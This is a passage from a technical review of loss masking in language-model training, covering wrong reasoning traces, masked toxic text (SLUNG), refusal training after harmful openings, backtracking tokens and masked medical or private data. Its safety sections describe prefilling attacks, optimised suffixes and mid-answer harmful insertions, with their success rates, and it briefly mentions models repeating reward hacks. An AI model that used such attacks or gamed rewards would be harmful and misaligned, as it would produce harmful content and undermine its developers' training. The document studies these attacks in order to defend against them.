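With ten wrong options, the right one stays the most common until about 91% of the steps are wrong, compared with 50% with only one wrong option.

Decoding matters as much as the data. Sampling at temperature 1 picks each option with its learned probability. Sampling at a lower temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, which favours the most probable option. With half the steps wrong, the chance of picking the right one is:

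| Temperature | Ten scattered mistakes | One repeated mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | Tie |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The scattering of mistakes doesn't protect a model sampled at temperature 1. An ideal model trained with the mask would choose correctly at every temperature, because its only targets would be correct steps. The mask should therefore help most when a developer samples from the model, but Ye and colleagues mainly tested decoding that hides this advantage.

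The mistakes also have to differ from one another at the token where the choice begins. If ten wrong actions all start with "open" and the right one starts with "search", those two first tokens each get 50%, however varied the file names that follow. Real models also don't match the frequencies exactly. The two to four retries per problem at $p = 0.5$ are more than exact matching predicts for greedy decoding.

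### Unmasked wrong turns in reasoning traces

Developers often fine-tune smaller models on the long traces of working that reasoning models write before they answer. They usually discard traces with wrong answers, but several studies kept these traces without masking them and found surprisingly little harm.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained one set of student models on the 22,222 correct solutions and another on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. Yu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding can't explain the result.

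Yu and colleagues also retested the students on the training problems. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on wrong solutions got 34.6% of the problems right, up from about 13% before training, so it had evidently not memorised the wrong answers. A counterpart trained on correct solutions did only slightly better, at 36.4%. They argue that the students learned how to structure long reasoning, which a wrong solution can demonstrate nearly as well as a right one. The mistakes probably also varied, since a model that fails the same problem several times can fail in different ways.

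Other results agree, with complications. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.3% after training on a weaker teacher's incorrect traces and 53.5% after training on its correct ones. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on the AIME25 competition problems after training on all 1,000 traces and 43.3% after training on only the 421 correct ones. But the gap is two problems out of 30, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large.

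Wrong traces are less useful on tasks where they contain less to learn from. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned more mathematics from a larger model's wrong-answer solutions than from correct solutions written by people. They suggest that text written by a related model is easier to learn from, and that many steps in the wrong-answer solutions are valid. Wrong traces helped much less on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, where three models scored 16–21% after training on them, compared with 34–38% after training on correct traces. They decoded greedily throughout, so greedy decoding doesn't guarantee that mistakes in the training data are harmless.

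Repeated mistakes with no correction can severely reduce a model's accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) planted errors in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, using one type of error per dataset, such as the wrong operation. A third of the versions had wrong working that led to a wrong answer, a third had wrong working with the right answer, and a third had correct working with a wrong answer. Averaged over all versions, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell steadily from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. In the worst version it fell almost to zero. At a corruption rate of 100%, even scattered mistakes would be harmful, because the data contains no clean solutions.

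Reinforcement learning then brought these models back to about 60%, within two points of a model that started from clean data. The damage was reversible, at least where a reward could check the final answer. Misra and colleagues tested only one small model on simple problems.

The strongest evidence that students inherit unmasked wrong turns comes from a study of traces that all ended in the right answer. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained four models on DeepSeek-R1's or gpt-oss-120b's solutions to the same roughly 500,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 branches into alternative ideas more often, and its students did too, and often got stuck in redundant branches. They scored 5 to 21 points lower on average than gpt-oss-120b's students, and allowing longer answers didn't close the gap. Removing the traces that branched most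 often raised the average by 3.6%, despite leaving less data.

This kind of flaw has a consistent style, although the individual wrong ideas differ. It can also reduce accuracy even when the model eventually abandons the wrong idea. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) edited incorrect traces by two models and found that deleting a failed branch raised the chance of reaching the right answer by roughly 8–14%.

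Deleting every sign of doubt would hurt performance, though. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), removing phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from the training traces reduced performance by 49.1% in relative terms. This removed the signals of self-correction but left the wrong turns in place, so the drop shows that the recovery is valuable, not that the mistakes are.

None of these trace studies compares masked with unmasked training on the same traces, but they do suggest that coarse masks could have a drawback. *Agentic-R1* (2025) masks whole segments of failed reasoning that come before a successful attempt, and Han and colleagues mask whole wrong solutions. If models learn nearly as much from such text as from correct reasoning, these masks exclude useful training text along with the errors.

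### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies differ in the kind of mistake, the stage of training, model size and decoding, often all at once.

| Study | Mistakes | Training | Parameters | Decoding | Result without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Scattered, corrected at once | From scratch | About 0.1 billion | Greedy or beam search | Same as with a mask |
| Ye and colleagues | Scattered, corrected at once | LoRA | About 0.1 billion | Greedy or beam search | 0.8–5.3 points below masked |
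| Yu and colleagues | A model's own wrong solutions | Fine-tuning | 1.7–8 billion | Temperature 1 | 97.7% of the accuracy from correct traces |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | A model's own wrong solutions | Fine-tuning | 1.5–8 billion | Greedy | About half the accuracy from correct traces |
| Misra and colleagues | One planted type per dataset, uncorrected | Fine-tuning | 1 billion | Two attempts per problem | Falls from 43.6% to 13.8% |
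| Li and colleagues | Redundant branches, right final answer | Fine-tuning | 7–32 billion | Averaged over many attempts | 5–21 points below a less branching teacher |

The sharpest conflict is between Ye and colleagues, who found the mask unnecessary, and the AgentRefine study, in which removing it made the agent much worse. The amount of training data is a plausible explanation. AgentRefine used 8,000 examples, while Ye and colleagues trained from scratch on tens of millions of sequences. With that much data, a model can learn exactly when each step is wrong, whereas a model trained on far less may learn only that wrong steps are common. But the two studies also differ in model, task and type of mistake, so this remains a guess. To settle it, someone would have to fine-tune the same pretrained model on scattered and repeated mistakes, with and without a mask, and test it at several temperatures.

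Agents' mistakes probably fall between the two extremes. Wrong file paths differ from project to project, but a habit such as editing code before reproducing the bug recurs in much the same form. JetBrains Research estimated that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, so even if an agent kept making the same mistake, the right step would usually be more common. That may be one reason masking helps software agents only slightly. But in situations where the teacher usually fails, the wrong step may be the most common one in the data.

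Reward hacks are more likely to be systematic, because a trick that works on one test often works on many. A model that has found one will tend to repeat it, usually without a correction afterwards. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines a simpler case, a formatting flaw in which every training example contains an empty reasoning block. Ordinary training rewards the model for writing an empty block each time, and the paper tests masking the block as a remedy.

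Scattering helps less with harmful text. If ten different insults each have a probability of 5%, the model's sampled reply will be an insult half the time. For a mathematics problem, it's usually enough for the best answer to be the most likely one, but a developer who wants to prevent insults has to lower their combined probability. Harmful text also rarely comes with a correction that would limit the damage.

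## Can a model learn to understand harmful text without learning to write it?

Small models can learn to understand harmful text without learning to write it, at least to a useful degree. When a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on toxic comments with their loss masked, it became better at telling toxic text from harmless text, and its output was clearly less toxic than that of a model trained on the same comments without masking. Masking can also be used to train a model to break off a harmful answer. This works well when an attacker has written the harmful opening, but in one study it had little effect on answers that the models began themselves.

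### The toxic-comment experiment

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data so that the model won't reproduce it. But the model then learns from few examples of abuse, which is a drawback when it has to recognise abuse, for example as a content moderator. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed SLUNG ("Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate"), a method that is meant to avoid this trade-off.

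The researchers took OLMo 1B, an open model, near the end of its pretraining and ran the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with some of the documents replaced by toxic Reddit text. The Reddit documents contained about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total, and had all failed the toxicity filter that OLMo's developers had used on its original training data. Because of that filtering, any new skill at recognising abuse probably came from the Reddit documents.

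A document that fails a toxicity filter still contains plenty of harmless sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore used a small classifier that scores each sentence from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and sorted the sentences into three groups. They compared five versions of the model:

| Version | Not toxic (score below 0.0001), 97M tokens | Possibly toxic, 81M tokens | Definitely toxic (above 0.99), 34M tokens |
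|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Loss mask | Loss mask |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss |

The mask covers 115 million tokens, or 54% of the Reddit text. The unlikelihood version of SLUNG trained normally on the 81 million doubtful tokens that the masked version skipped, so a difference between their results can't be attributed to the unlikelihood loss alone.

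Wang and colleagues measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily a model produces toxic text. They decoded greedily and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. They measured understanding with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They trained the probe on the last-layer hidden states for 8,000 online comments and tested it on 2,000 others, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

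Wang and colleagues trained each version three times. The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other version. The control wrote the least, but its probe performed worst. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve the probe. Both SLUNG versions beat the toxic baseline on both measures, and both still offered the best trade-offs after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on 150,000 example requests and answers).

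The paper's abstract claims that SLUNG improves understanding of harmful text "without increasing its generation". A safer claim is that generation increases only a little, since the control wrote the least toxic text. A further experiment, with 1 billion training tokens and one run per setting, varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens. With more toxic text, the probe improved for both the toxic baseline and the masked model, but generated toxicity also rose, though much less in the masked model. Part of the masked model's rise may come from toxic sentences that the classifier scored as harmless, which the model trained on as usual.

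Greedy decoding probably hides some of the increase, since it produces an insult only when the insult is the most probable continuation. Sampling several continuations per prompt would show any hidden increase.

Masking did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. On text like OLMo's original training data, the four retrained versions scored between 10.82 and 10.83. On harmless Reddit text, the masked model scored 17.14, the low-risk baseline 17.19 and the unlikelihood model 17.91. Penalising toxic comments seems to have made the unlikelihood model slightly worse at predicting harmless comments in the same style, which is a reason to prefer the mask where harmful and harmless text look alike.

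These results all come from one small model that had nearly finished pretraining. Wang and colleagues chose this design to save computing power, and they call for repeating the test on a model trained from scratch. The original OLMo could already write some toxic text, so the experiment can show only that masking adds little to an existing ability. A model whose loss had always excluded toxic text might be harder to prompt into writing it, or it might still pick up the ability from words and grammar learned elsewhere.

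### How good a test of understanding is a probe?

The masked model's probe beat the toxic baseline's, which is odd because both models were trained with the same comments in their input. The toxic baseline's loss also included every token that the masked model's did, plus 115 million more.

The masked model's advantage over the toxic baseline may come from the layer that the probe reads. The last layer's output at each position serves only to predict the next token, so no loss trains it directly where that token is masked. In the toxic baseline, training may fill this output with details about which word comes next, which could make it harder for the probe to detect that the comment is toxic. If so, the advantage might shrink or disappear at earlier layers. This is a guess, but probing several layers would test it.

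Whether a probe can tell that a model distinguishes harmful from harmless text also depends on which token it reads. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes linear probes on models' hidden states at many points in harmful and harmless answers. At the last token the model had written, the two kinds of answer became harder to separate as the answers grew longer. The researchers then inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn and probed the hidden states there. Those hidden states separated the two kinds clearly, and the separation grew clearer further into the answer.

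Even a perfect probe shows only that the hidden states contain information about toxicity. The model may not use that information when it generates a reply. A stricter test would require the model to use it, for example by labelling a comment or responding to it sensibly.

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) built this kind of response into training. They added a special warning token and trained three models to produce it during harmful answers. The harmful text is in the context, but at positions before the warning, the loss trains the model to predict the warning instead of the next harmful word. After the warning, a second loss term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. The model therefore learns to flag a harmful answer rather than to stop writing it, and the provider can block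 anything flagged.

The models trained on single exchanges, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that the warning token also worked in longer conversations. Its probability stayed low through harmless turns and rose sharply when harmful content appeared. They flagged an answer if the probability passed 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model, so the token didn't have to be the model's most likely choice. The warning is better evidence of understanding than a separately trained probe would be, because the model itself produces it.

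The labels are another weak point. A classifier that scores single sentences can miss an insult that depends on the previous comment, and toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text in African-American English. Under a mask, false alarms do little harm unless they cluster in one dialect, because the model is then trained less on writing that dialect. Wang and colleagues at least used different classifiers for training and testing, so the model couldn't score well merely by avoiding what the training classifier flags.

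### Learning about authors without naming them

The second SLUNG experiment simulates the problem of copyrighted text, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained on the answers alone and masked the authors' names. At test time, they gave the model the questions, which usually contain the author's name.

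They counted how many replies included the first or last name of any invented author. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were fully or partly correct, after checking its judgements against human ones on 15 replies. All figures are percentages of replies.

| Version | Contains a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B without fine-tuning | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
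| Direct training, names included | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The masked model clearly learned about the authors, since its share of fully correct replies rose from 3.5% to 20.8%. That was 7.4 percentage points below direct training. Perhaps a model that repeats the name recreates a context like the one in which it learned the facts.

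The naming rate fell from 57.5% to 4.1%, almost as low as with a loss that penalises names. This result is more puzzling, because a mask should affect the name's probability only through side effects. When asked what one author was best known for, the masked model began its reply with "She is best known for", whereas the directly trained model began with her name.

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to generate certain tokens is enough to discourage the model from producing them. But that doesn't explain why the model produced them less often than one with no fine-tuning, which had no such incentive either. More likely, the model learned from the unmasked words around the names to refer to the authors in another way.

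A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model can't tell in advance whether a sentence in the training answers will refer to an author by name or by another word, such as "she". Let $q_y$ be the share of such places where word $y$ appears, and $p_y$ the probability the model gives it. With the name masked, the average loss at these places is

$$L = -\sum_{y \neq \text{name}} q_y \log p_y$$

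The probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability on the name is lost to the words that count. The loss is lowest when

$$p_{\text{name}} = 0, \qquad p_y = \frac{q_y}{1 - q_{\text{name}}}$$

If the name appears in 60% of these places and "she" in 40%, ordinary training leads to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but masked training leads to 0 and 1. The name's probability falls even though its masked occurrences add nothing to the loss, because training raises the probability of "she" where "she" appears, and this lowers the probability of every other word.

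If the model could tell exactly where a name would come next, it would get no such training at those places and might keep copying names from the question. Real models lie somewhere in between. The calculation also suggests that masking suppresses a token best when harmless alternatives, such as pronouns in place of names, appear unmasked in similar places. A long copyrighted passage has no such easy substitute.

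The directly trained model is a fairer baseline than the model without fine-tuning. Its naming rate also fell, from 57.5% to 34.3%, although its loss rewarded names. So part of the masked model's drop probably comes from learning the style of the answers, and roughly the remaining 30 points from the mask. The 30-point estimate is rough because the direct-training rate has a reported uncertainty of 9.2 points.

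Someone could test the explanation by replacing the names with pronouns and training on the result without a mask. If the naming rate fell just as low, the phrasing would be enough to explain the low rate. The experiment also doesn't show that the masked model can't produce the names, although Wang and colleagues write that the models "cannot name" the entities. The questions supplied the names, so the test measured how often the model repeated them. For copyrighted text, asking which author wrote a given book would be a more useful test.

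### Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening

In the toxic-comment experiment, a masked insult often comes before a harmless sentence that counts fully toward the loss, so the model is trained to follow harmful text with harmless text. Some safety research does this deliberately, using a harmful opening as context and a refusal as the target.

Safety training often affects little more than the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening prevented most harmful answers even in the base model, which had no safety training. That model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

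The reverse also holds. In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor, the probability of the first harmful word. If an attacker supplies that word, only the second factor matters, and it may be as high as it was before the training. This resembles the covariate shift that Ross and Bagnell described, because people don't write demonstrations in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, so the model hasn't been trained on what to do there.

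*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation of why training on whole refusals doesn't solve this. Once the model has read "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. Training therefore mostly changes how the model starts its answer.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request. Otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which broke off abruptly, for example a few words into an instruction. The loss covered only the refusal. They also trained the model on its own replies to ordinary requests, to keep it useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, in percent.

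| Attack | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix added to the request, HEx-PHI benchmark | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench benchmark | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI benchmark | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct benchmark | 84.3 | 1.0 |

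The training helped against all three kinds of attack, although it imitates only prefilling. Optimised suffixes still succeeded 18–19% of the time. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Some of the improvement may come from training on additional ordinary refusals, because the original model it was compared with had no extra training. The model remained vulnerable to an attacker who could fine-tune it on harmful examples.

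The recovery examples cover only the first 100 tokens of an answer. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, an attack can also work by inserting harmful text later in the answer, so covering the opening alone isn't enough.

### Does the model stop answers it began itself?

Prefilling tests whether a model can recover from text that someone else wrote. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token so that models could recover from their own harmful text. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only what follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer answer.

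To build training examples, they cut unsafe answers at random points until a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled the opening unsafe. They then trained base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on the reset token and a safe answer, with no loss on the unsafe opening. They tested the trained models on 1,033 harmful prompts.

| Training | Gemma: unsafe answers | Gemma: resets | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: resets |
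|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| Masked fine-tuning with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then preference training | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| Masked fine-tuning, then preference training with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

Masked fine-tuning alone barely taught the models to reset. The Llama model reset on about two prompts and answered about 50 unsafely. Even if both resets prevented an unsafe answer, it reset in only about 4% of the cases that needed it. By the same calculation, the Gemma model reset in at most 21%.

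Most of the gain came from the second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred text is an unsafe opening $u$, then the reset token $R$ and a safe answer $s$. The rejected text is the same opening with its unsafe continuation $c$. DPO compares their log-probabilities, and the shared opening cancels:

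$$\log \pi(u,R,s \mid x) - \log \pi(u,c \mid x) = \log \pi(R,s \mid x,u) - \log \pi(c \mid x,u)$$

Like a loss mask, DPO therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the opening. But it also lowers the probability of the whole unsafe continuation relative to the reset, whereas masked fine-tuning never trains on the continuation. This may be why DPO worked so much better, though the second stage also gave the models more practice at resetting.

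After DPO, the Llama model reset on half the prompts, although its counterpart without resets answered only 5.2% of them unsafely. Zhang and colleagues take the high rate as a sign that the model sometimes resets after a harmless opening. In one example, it had written only "Sure" before resetting. Another explanation is that a model that can reset might start unsafe answers more often. Distinguishing the two would require counting unsafe openings before and after training. The resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on these prompts, but the models almost never reset during evaluations unrelated to safety.

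Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, to filter the training data, find unsafe openings, and score the finished models for safety. The baselines trained on data filtered the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but harmful answers that the classifier misses would go undetected at every stage.

### Taking back part of an answer

A full reset needlessly discards useful text when a long answer contains only one offensive sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back to a point inside the answer instead. After a harmful passage, the model produces a special token, copies out the passage to be withdrawn, and writes a replacement. The training set had 128,000 question-and-answer pairs from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

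Sel and colleagues say that they do not fine-tune the model to generate the harmful parts. That is true of the passage's first appearance, but the loss includes the tokens in the copy. Copying text from the context is easy for a model, so the loss on these tokens is probably small. Still, the model is trained directly to write harmful text, though only after the special token. In prefilling tests on four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the rate of unsafe continuations fell from 52–77% to 5–9%.

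Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, removed the need for a copy. The model outputs the number of tokens to delete, and the software deletes them from what the user sees. They also found that a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model on ordinary questions, which they blame on the poor quality of the training answers. Their new data starts from good answers and plants a harmful passage in each. The developer knows where the planted passage begins and ends, so no classifier is needed, and the original answer supplies the right continuation. With this data, the win rate was 49.4%.

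However, their definition of a training example ends the input just before the harmful passage, so the model would have to delete text it hasn't read. That would be removal rather than masking. Since they describe the data as masked, this may be a notation error.

When an attacker inserted harmful text mid-answer, standard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters continued harmfully 68–81% of the time. Fine-tuning on the planted passages cut this to 3–6%, and adding reinforcement learning left it at 3–7%. Fine-tuning alone was enough here, but it barely changed how often Zhang and colleagues' models reset. The two studies used different methods and amounts of data, and their harmful text came from different sources. The inserted passages resembled the ones in training, while the models in the earlier study had to recognize harmful text they had written themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found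 the same gap in arithmetic, where models corrected planted mistakes far more often than natural ones.

Other recent work applies the idea to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a "Snowball Effect", in which a small deviation in the reasoning grows until the model can no longer correct itself. To prevent this, it fine-tunes the model on flawed reasoning followed by a correction. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. Some attempts begin with flawed reasoning that the researchers supply, and the model has to recover and give a safe and helpful answer. The paper reports better resistance to attacks and fewer needless refusals.

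Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own harmful text, but the reward must then also discourage that text. In Sel and colleagues' 2026 method, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it has no violation, or if it contains a violation, deletes it and continues well. A failed correction gets −0.2 and an uncorrected violation −1. A model that always deletes its violations successfully therefore gets no extra reward for avoiding them. This may be acceptable for a chat reply, because the user never sees the deleted words.

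## Does masked content still shape behaviour through the context?

Masked content can still shape a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the developer masked. Models trained with medical text in context but masked from the loss later needed about a quarter as much fine-tuning to relearn medicine as models trained without that text. By contrast, models trained with masked coding quirks in context almost never reproduced them. The evidence on masked mistakes in agents' trajectories is mostly indirect.

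Masked content could still shape behaviour in four ways. Training on later tokens may teach the model to represent the flawed text. The unmasked text may reveal what the masked text says. If a mistake goes uncorrected, the unmasked steps after it may teach the model to build on it. And a deployed model reads its own earlier mistakes, which may lead it to make more.

### Learning to represent masked text

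The best evidence of what a model learns from masked text comes from an experiment on medical knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted models that had as little medical knowledge as possible but were otherwise normal. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for the experiment have too little knowledge of weapons to measure. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages, and used a classifier to label every token as medical or not.

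They compared four treatments. The baseline trained on everything. Document filtering dropped whole documents that a second classifier labelled as medical. The third treatment applied a loss mask to the medical tokens, and the fourth, removal, replaced each of those tokens with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford point out a trade-off between masking tokens and removing them. Masking keeps the sentences coherent, but they warn that it might let the model form "non-trivial contextual representations" of the medical tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

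The paper's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters, meaning that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. This figure is for removal, so it doesn't measure the effect of loss masking. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss on medical text is also a test that favours masking, because the mask acts directly on that loss.

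A fairer test measures how easily an attacker can restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the baseline did. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's representations of a topic. The table shows how much fine-tuning text the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed, relative to RMU.

| Treatment | Fine-tuning tokens needed to match the baseline |
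|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss mask | 3 |
| Removal | 13 |

Removal was therefore about 4.3 times as hard to undo as masking, which would be expected if the masked model had learned to read medical text and only needed to learn to write it.

Labelling errors may explain part of the gap, though. Rathi and Radford estimate that their best classifier mislabels 11% of tokens, so some medical words stay in the loss under both treatments. The masked model probably learns more from these words, because it predicts them from the medical text around them, while the removal model must predict them from a row of placeholders.

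When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a slightly higher error rate made filtering much less effective. *DETER* (2026), a later paper that reuses their filter, cites similar evidence that filtering quickly weakens when a few medical documents get through. Critics of agent trajectories miss far more than this, and the one JetBrains Research used missed 72% of the harmful steps.

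The masked model also resembled the baseline in a test of refusals. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Compared with the baseline, the removal model refused new medical questions twice as often, and the masked model refused them slightly less often. They suggest that a filtered model learns to refuse by distinguishing tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Under a loss mask, medical words are never targets but appear constantly as context, which may make the two kinds of token harder to tell apart.

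The filtered models retained little that helped them answer questions. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they repeated medical words from the questions without making sense. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering seems to have left the smallest models with coarse representations, since a probe could tell medical text from other text almost as well as without filtering but was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

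The toxic-comment experiment suggests the same conclusion. Reading masked comments improved the model's representation of toxicity, although its own toxicity rose gradually as the number of comments grew.

A model can even learn to change its behaviour in response to a masked token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) places an invented marker word throughout part of the training text and sets its loss to zero, so the model learns to condition on the marker without being trained to write it. The researchers then fine-tuned this model and an otherwise identical one, trained without the mask, on risky advice. The model trained with the mask was markedly safer under an ordinary assistant prompt, for reasons the paper describes as poorly understood. The marker is a label rather than flawed content, but the result shows that masking a token's loss can change how the model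 learns to use it as context.

Masking an agent's mistakes is partly meant to teach the agent to recognise them, but the relearning result suggests a later risk. If a developer later trains the agent on unmasked runs containing the same mistake, the habit might return faster than if the mistake had been removed from the earlier training data.

Masking during fine-tuning probably has less effect than masking during pretraining, because the model has already been trained to predict similar mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that starting the mask 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, and fine-tuning starts later still.

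### Working out the masked text from the rest

Masking removes the flaw from the loss but usually leaves in text that refers to it. In the worked example, the agent admits in the recovery step that it guessed a file path, and that admission counts fully toward the loss.

This could matter because models can act on information that was in their training data but is absent from their prompt, even when no training example demonstrated the behaviour. This is called out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, for example one that always answers in German, without any examples of the chatbot doing so. When prompted to act as that chatbot, the model could answer in German, but only if the training data included many rewordings of each description.

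Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the dots*, fine-tuned a model on the distances between a city with a code name and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although its identity appeared in no training example. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complex.

A later paper, *Simple mechanistic explanations for out-of-context reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), offers a simple mechanism for many such results. It found that fine-tuning with LoRA often amounts to adding the same vector to the model's hidden states in every context. That vector pushes the model towards a general concept, which affects its behaviour on tasks outside the training data. The vector resembles the single shared weight in the earlier three-token example.

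None of these experiments masked a mistake and then tested whether the model made it. They do suggest what to watch for. A thousand recovery steps that each admit to guessing a path would supply the many rewordings that Berglund and colleagues needed. Recovery steps also reject the guess, however, which should push the other way. (A trait can even travel in unmasked tokens that never mention it, which is a particular worry with reward-hacked runs.)

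Masking works very well when the remaining text reveals nothing about the masked content. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OpenAI with private information. The method masks stretches of text to which a public reference model assigns low probability, on the theory that a secret will be improbable to a model that has never seen it. The masked tokens stay in the context.

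In one experiment, researchers planted a hundred invented private values, such as account numbers and recovery credentials, in chats about code. Each value appeared in a hundred chats. After fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, they gave it roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 completions.

They also gave each of ten imaginary programmers a harmless quirk, such as needless parentheses or semicolons between statements, and counted how often at least one of five sampled solutions showed the quirk.

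| Training | Private values recovered | Tasks showing the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 66.3% | 23.6% |
| Surprise-based mask, strongest setting | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Random mask of equal size | 66–80% (across settings) | 8.5% |

For the quirks, an ideal mask that covered exactly the right tokens gave 1%. So the model learned to use the new coding library that the chats were about but hardly picked up the quirks, even though they were in its training text.

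The random mask did not protect the private values because each one was repeated in a hundred chats. If the mask covers 30% of the tokens, a value still appears mostly unmasked in about 70 of those chats, which is more than enough for the model to memorise it. But the random mask did cut the display of quirks by almost two thirds. Someone who compared only masked and unmasked training would have attributed all of that drop to choosing the right tokens.

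These results are encouraging for similar flaws, such as an ugly but harmless coding habit. A secret key can't be guessed from the code around it, and needless parentheses don't change the code that follows. A mistaken step in a trajectory is different because later steps respond to it.

### Carrying on from an uncorrected mistake

How later steps respond to a masked step determines what the model learns from them. In a variant of the earlier example, an agent has to fix a crash on dates without a year, and the issue asks for a clear error message. The agent wrongly decides that a missing year should mean the current one, and a developer masks that step. The run could then continue in two ways.

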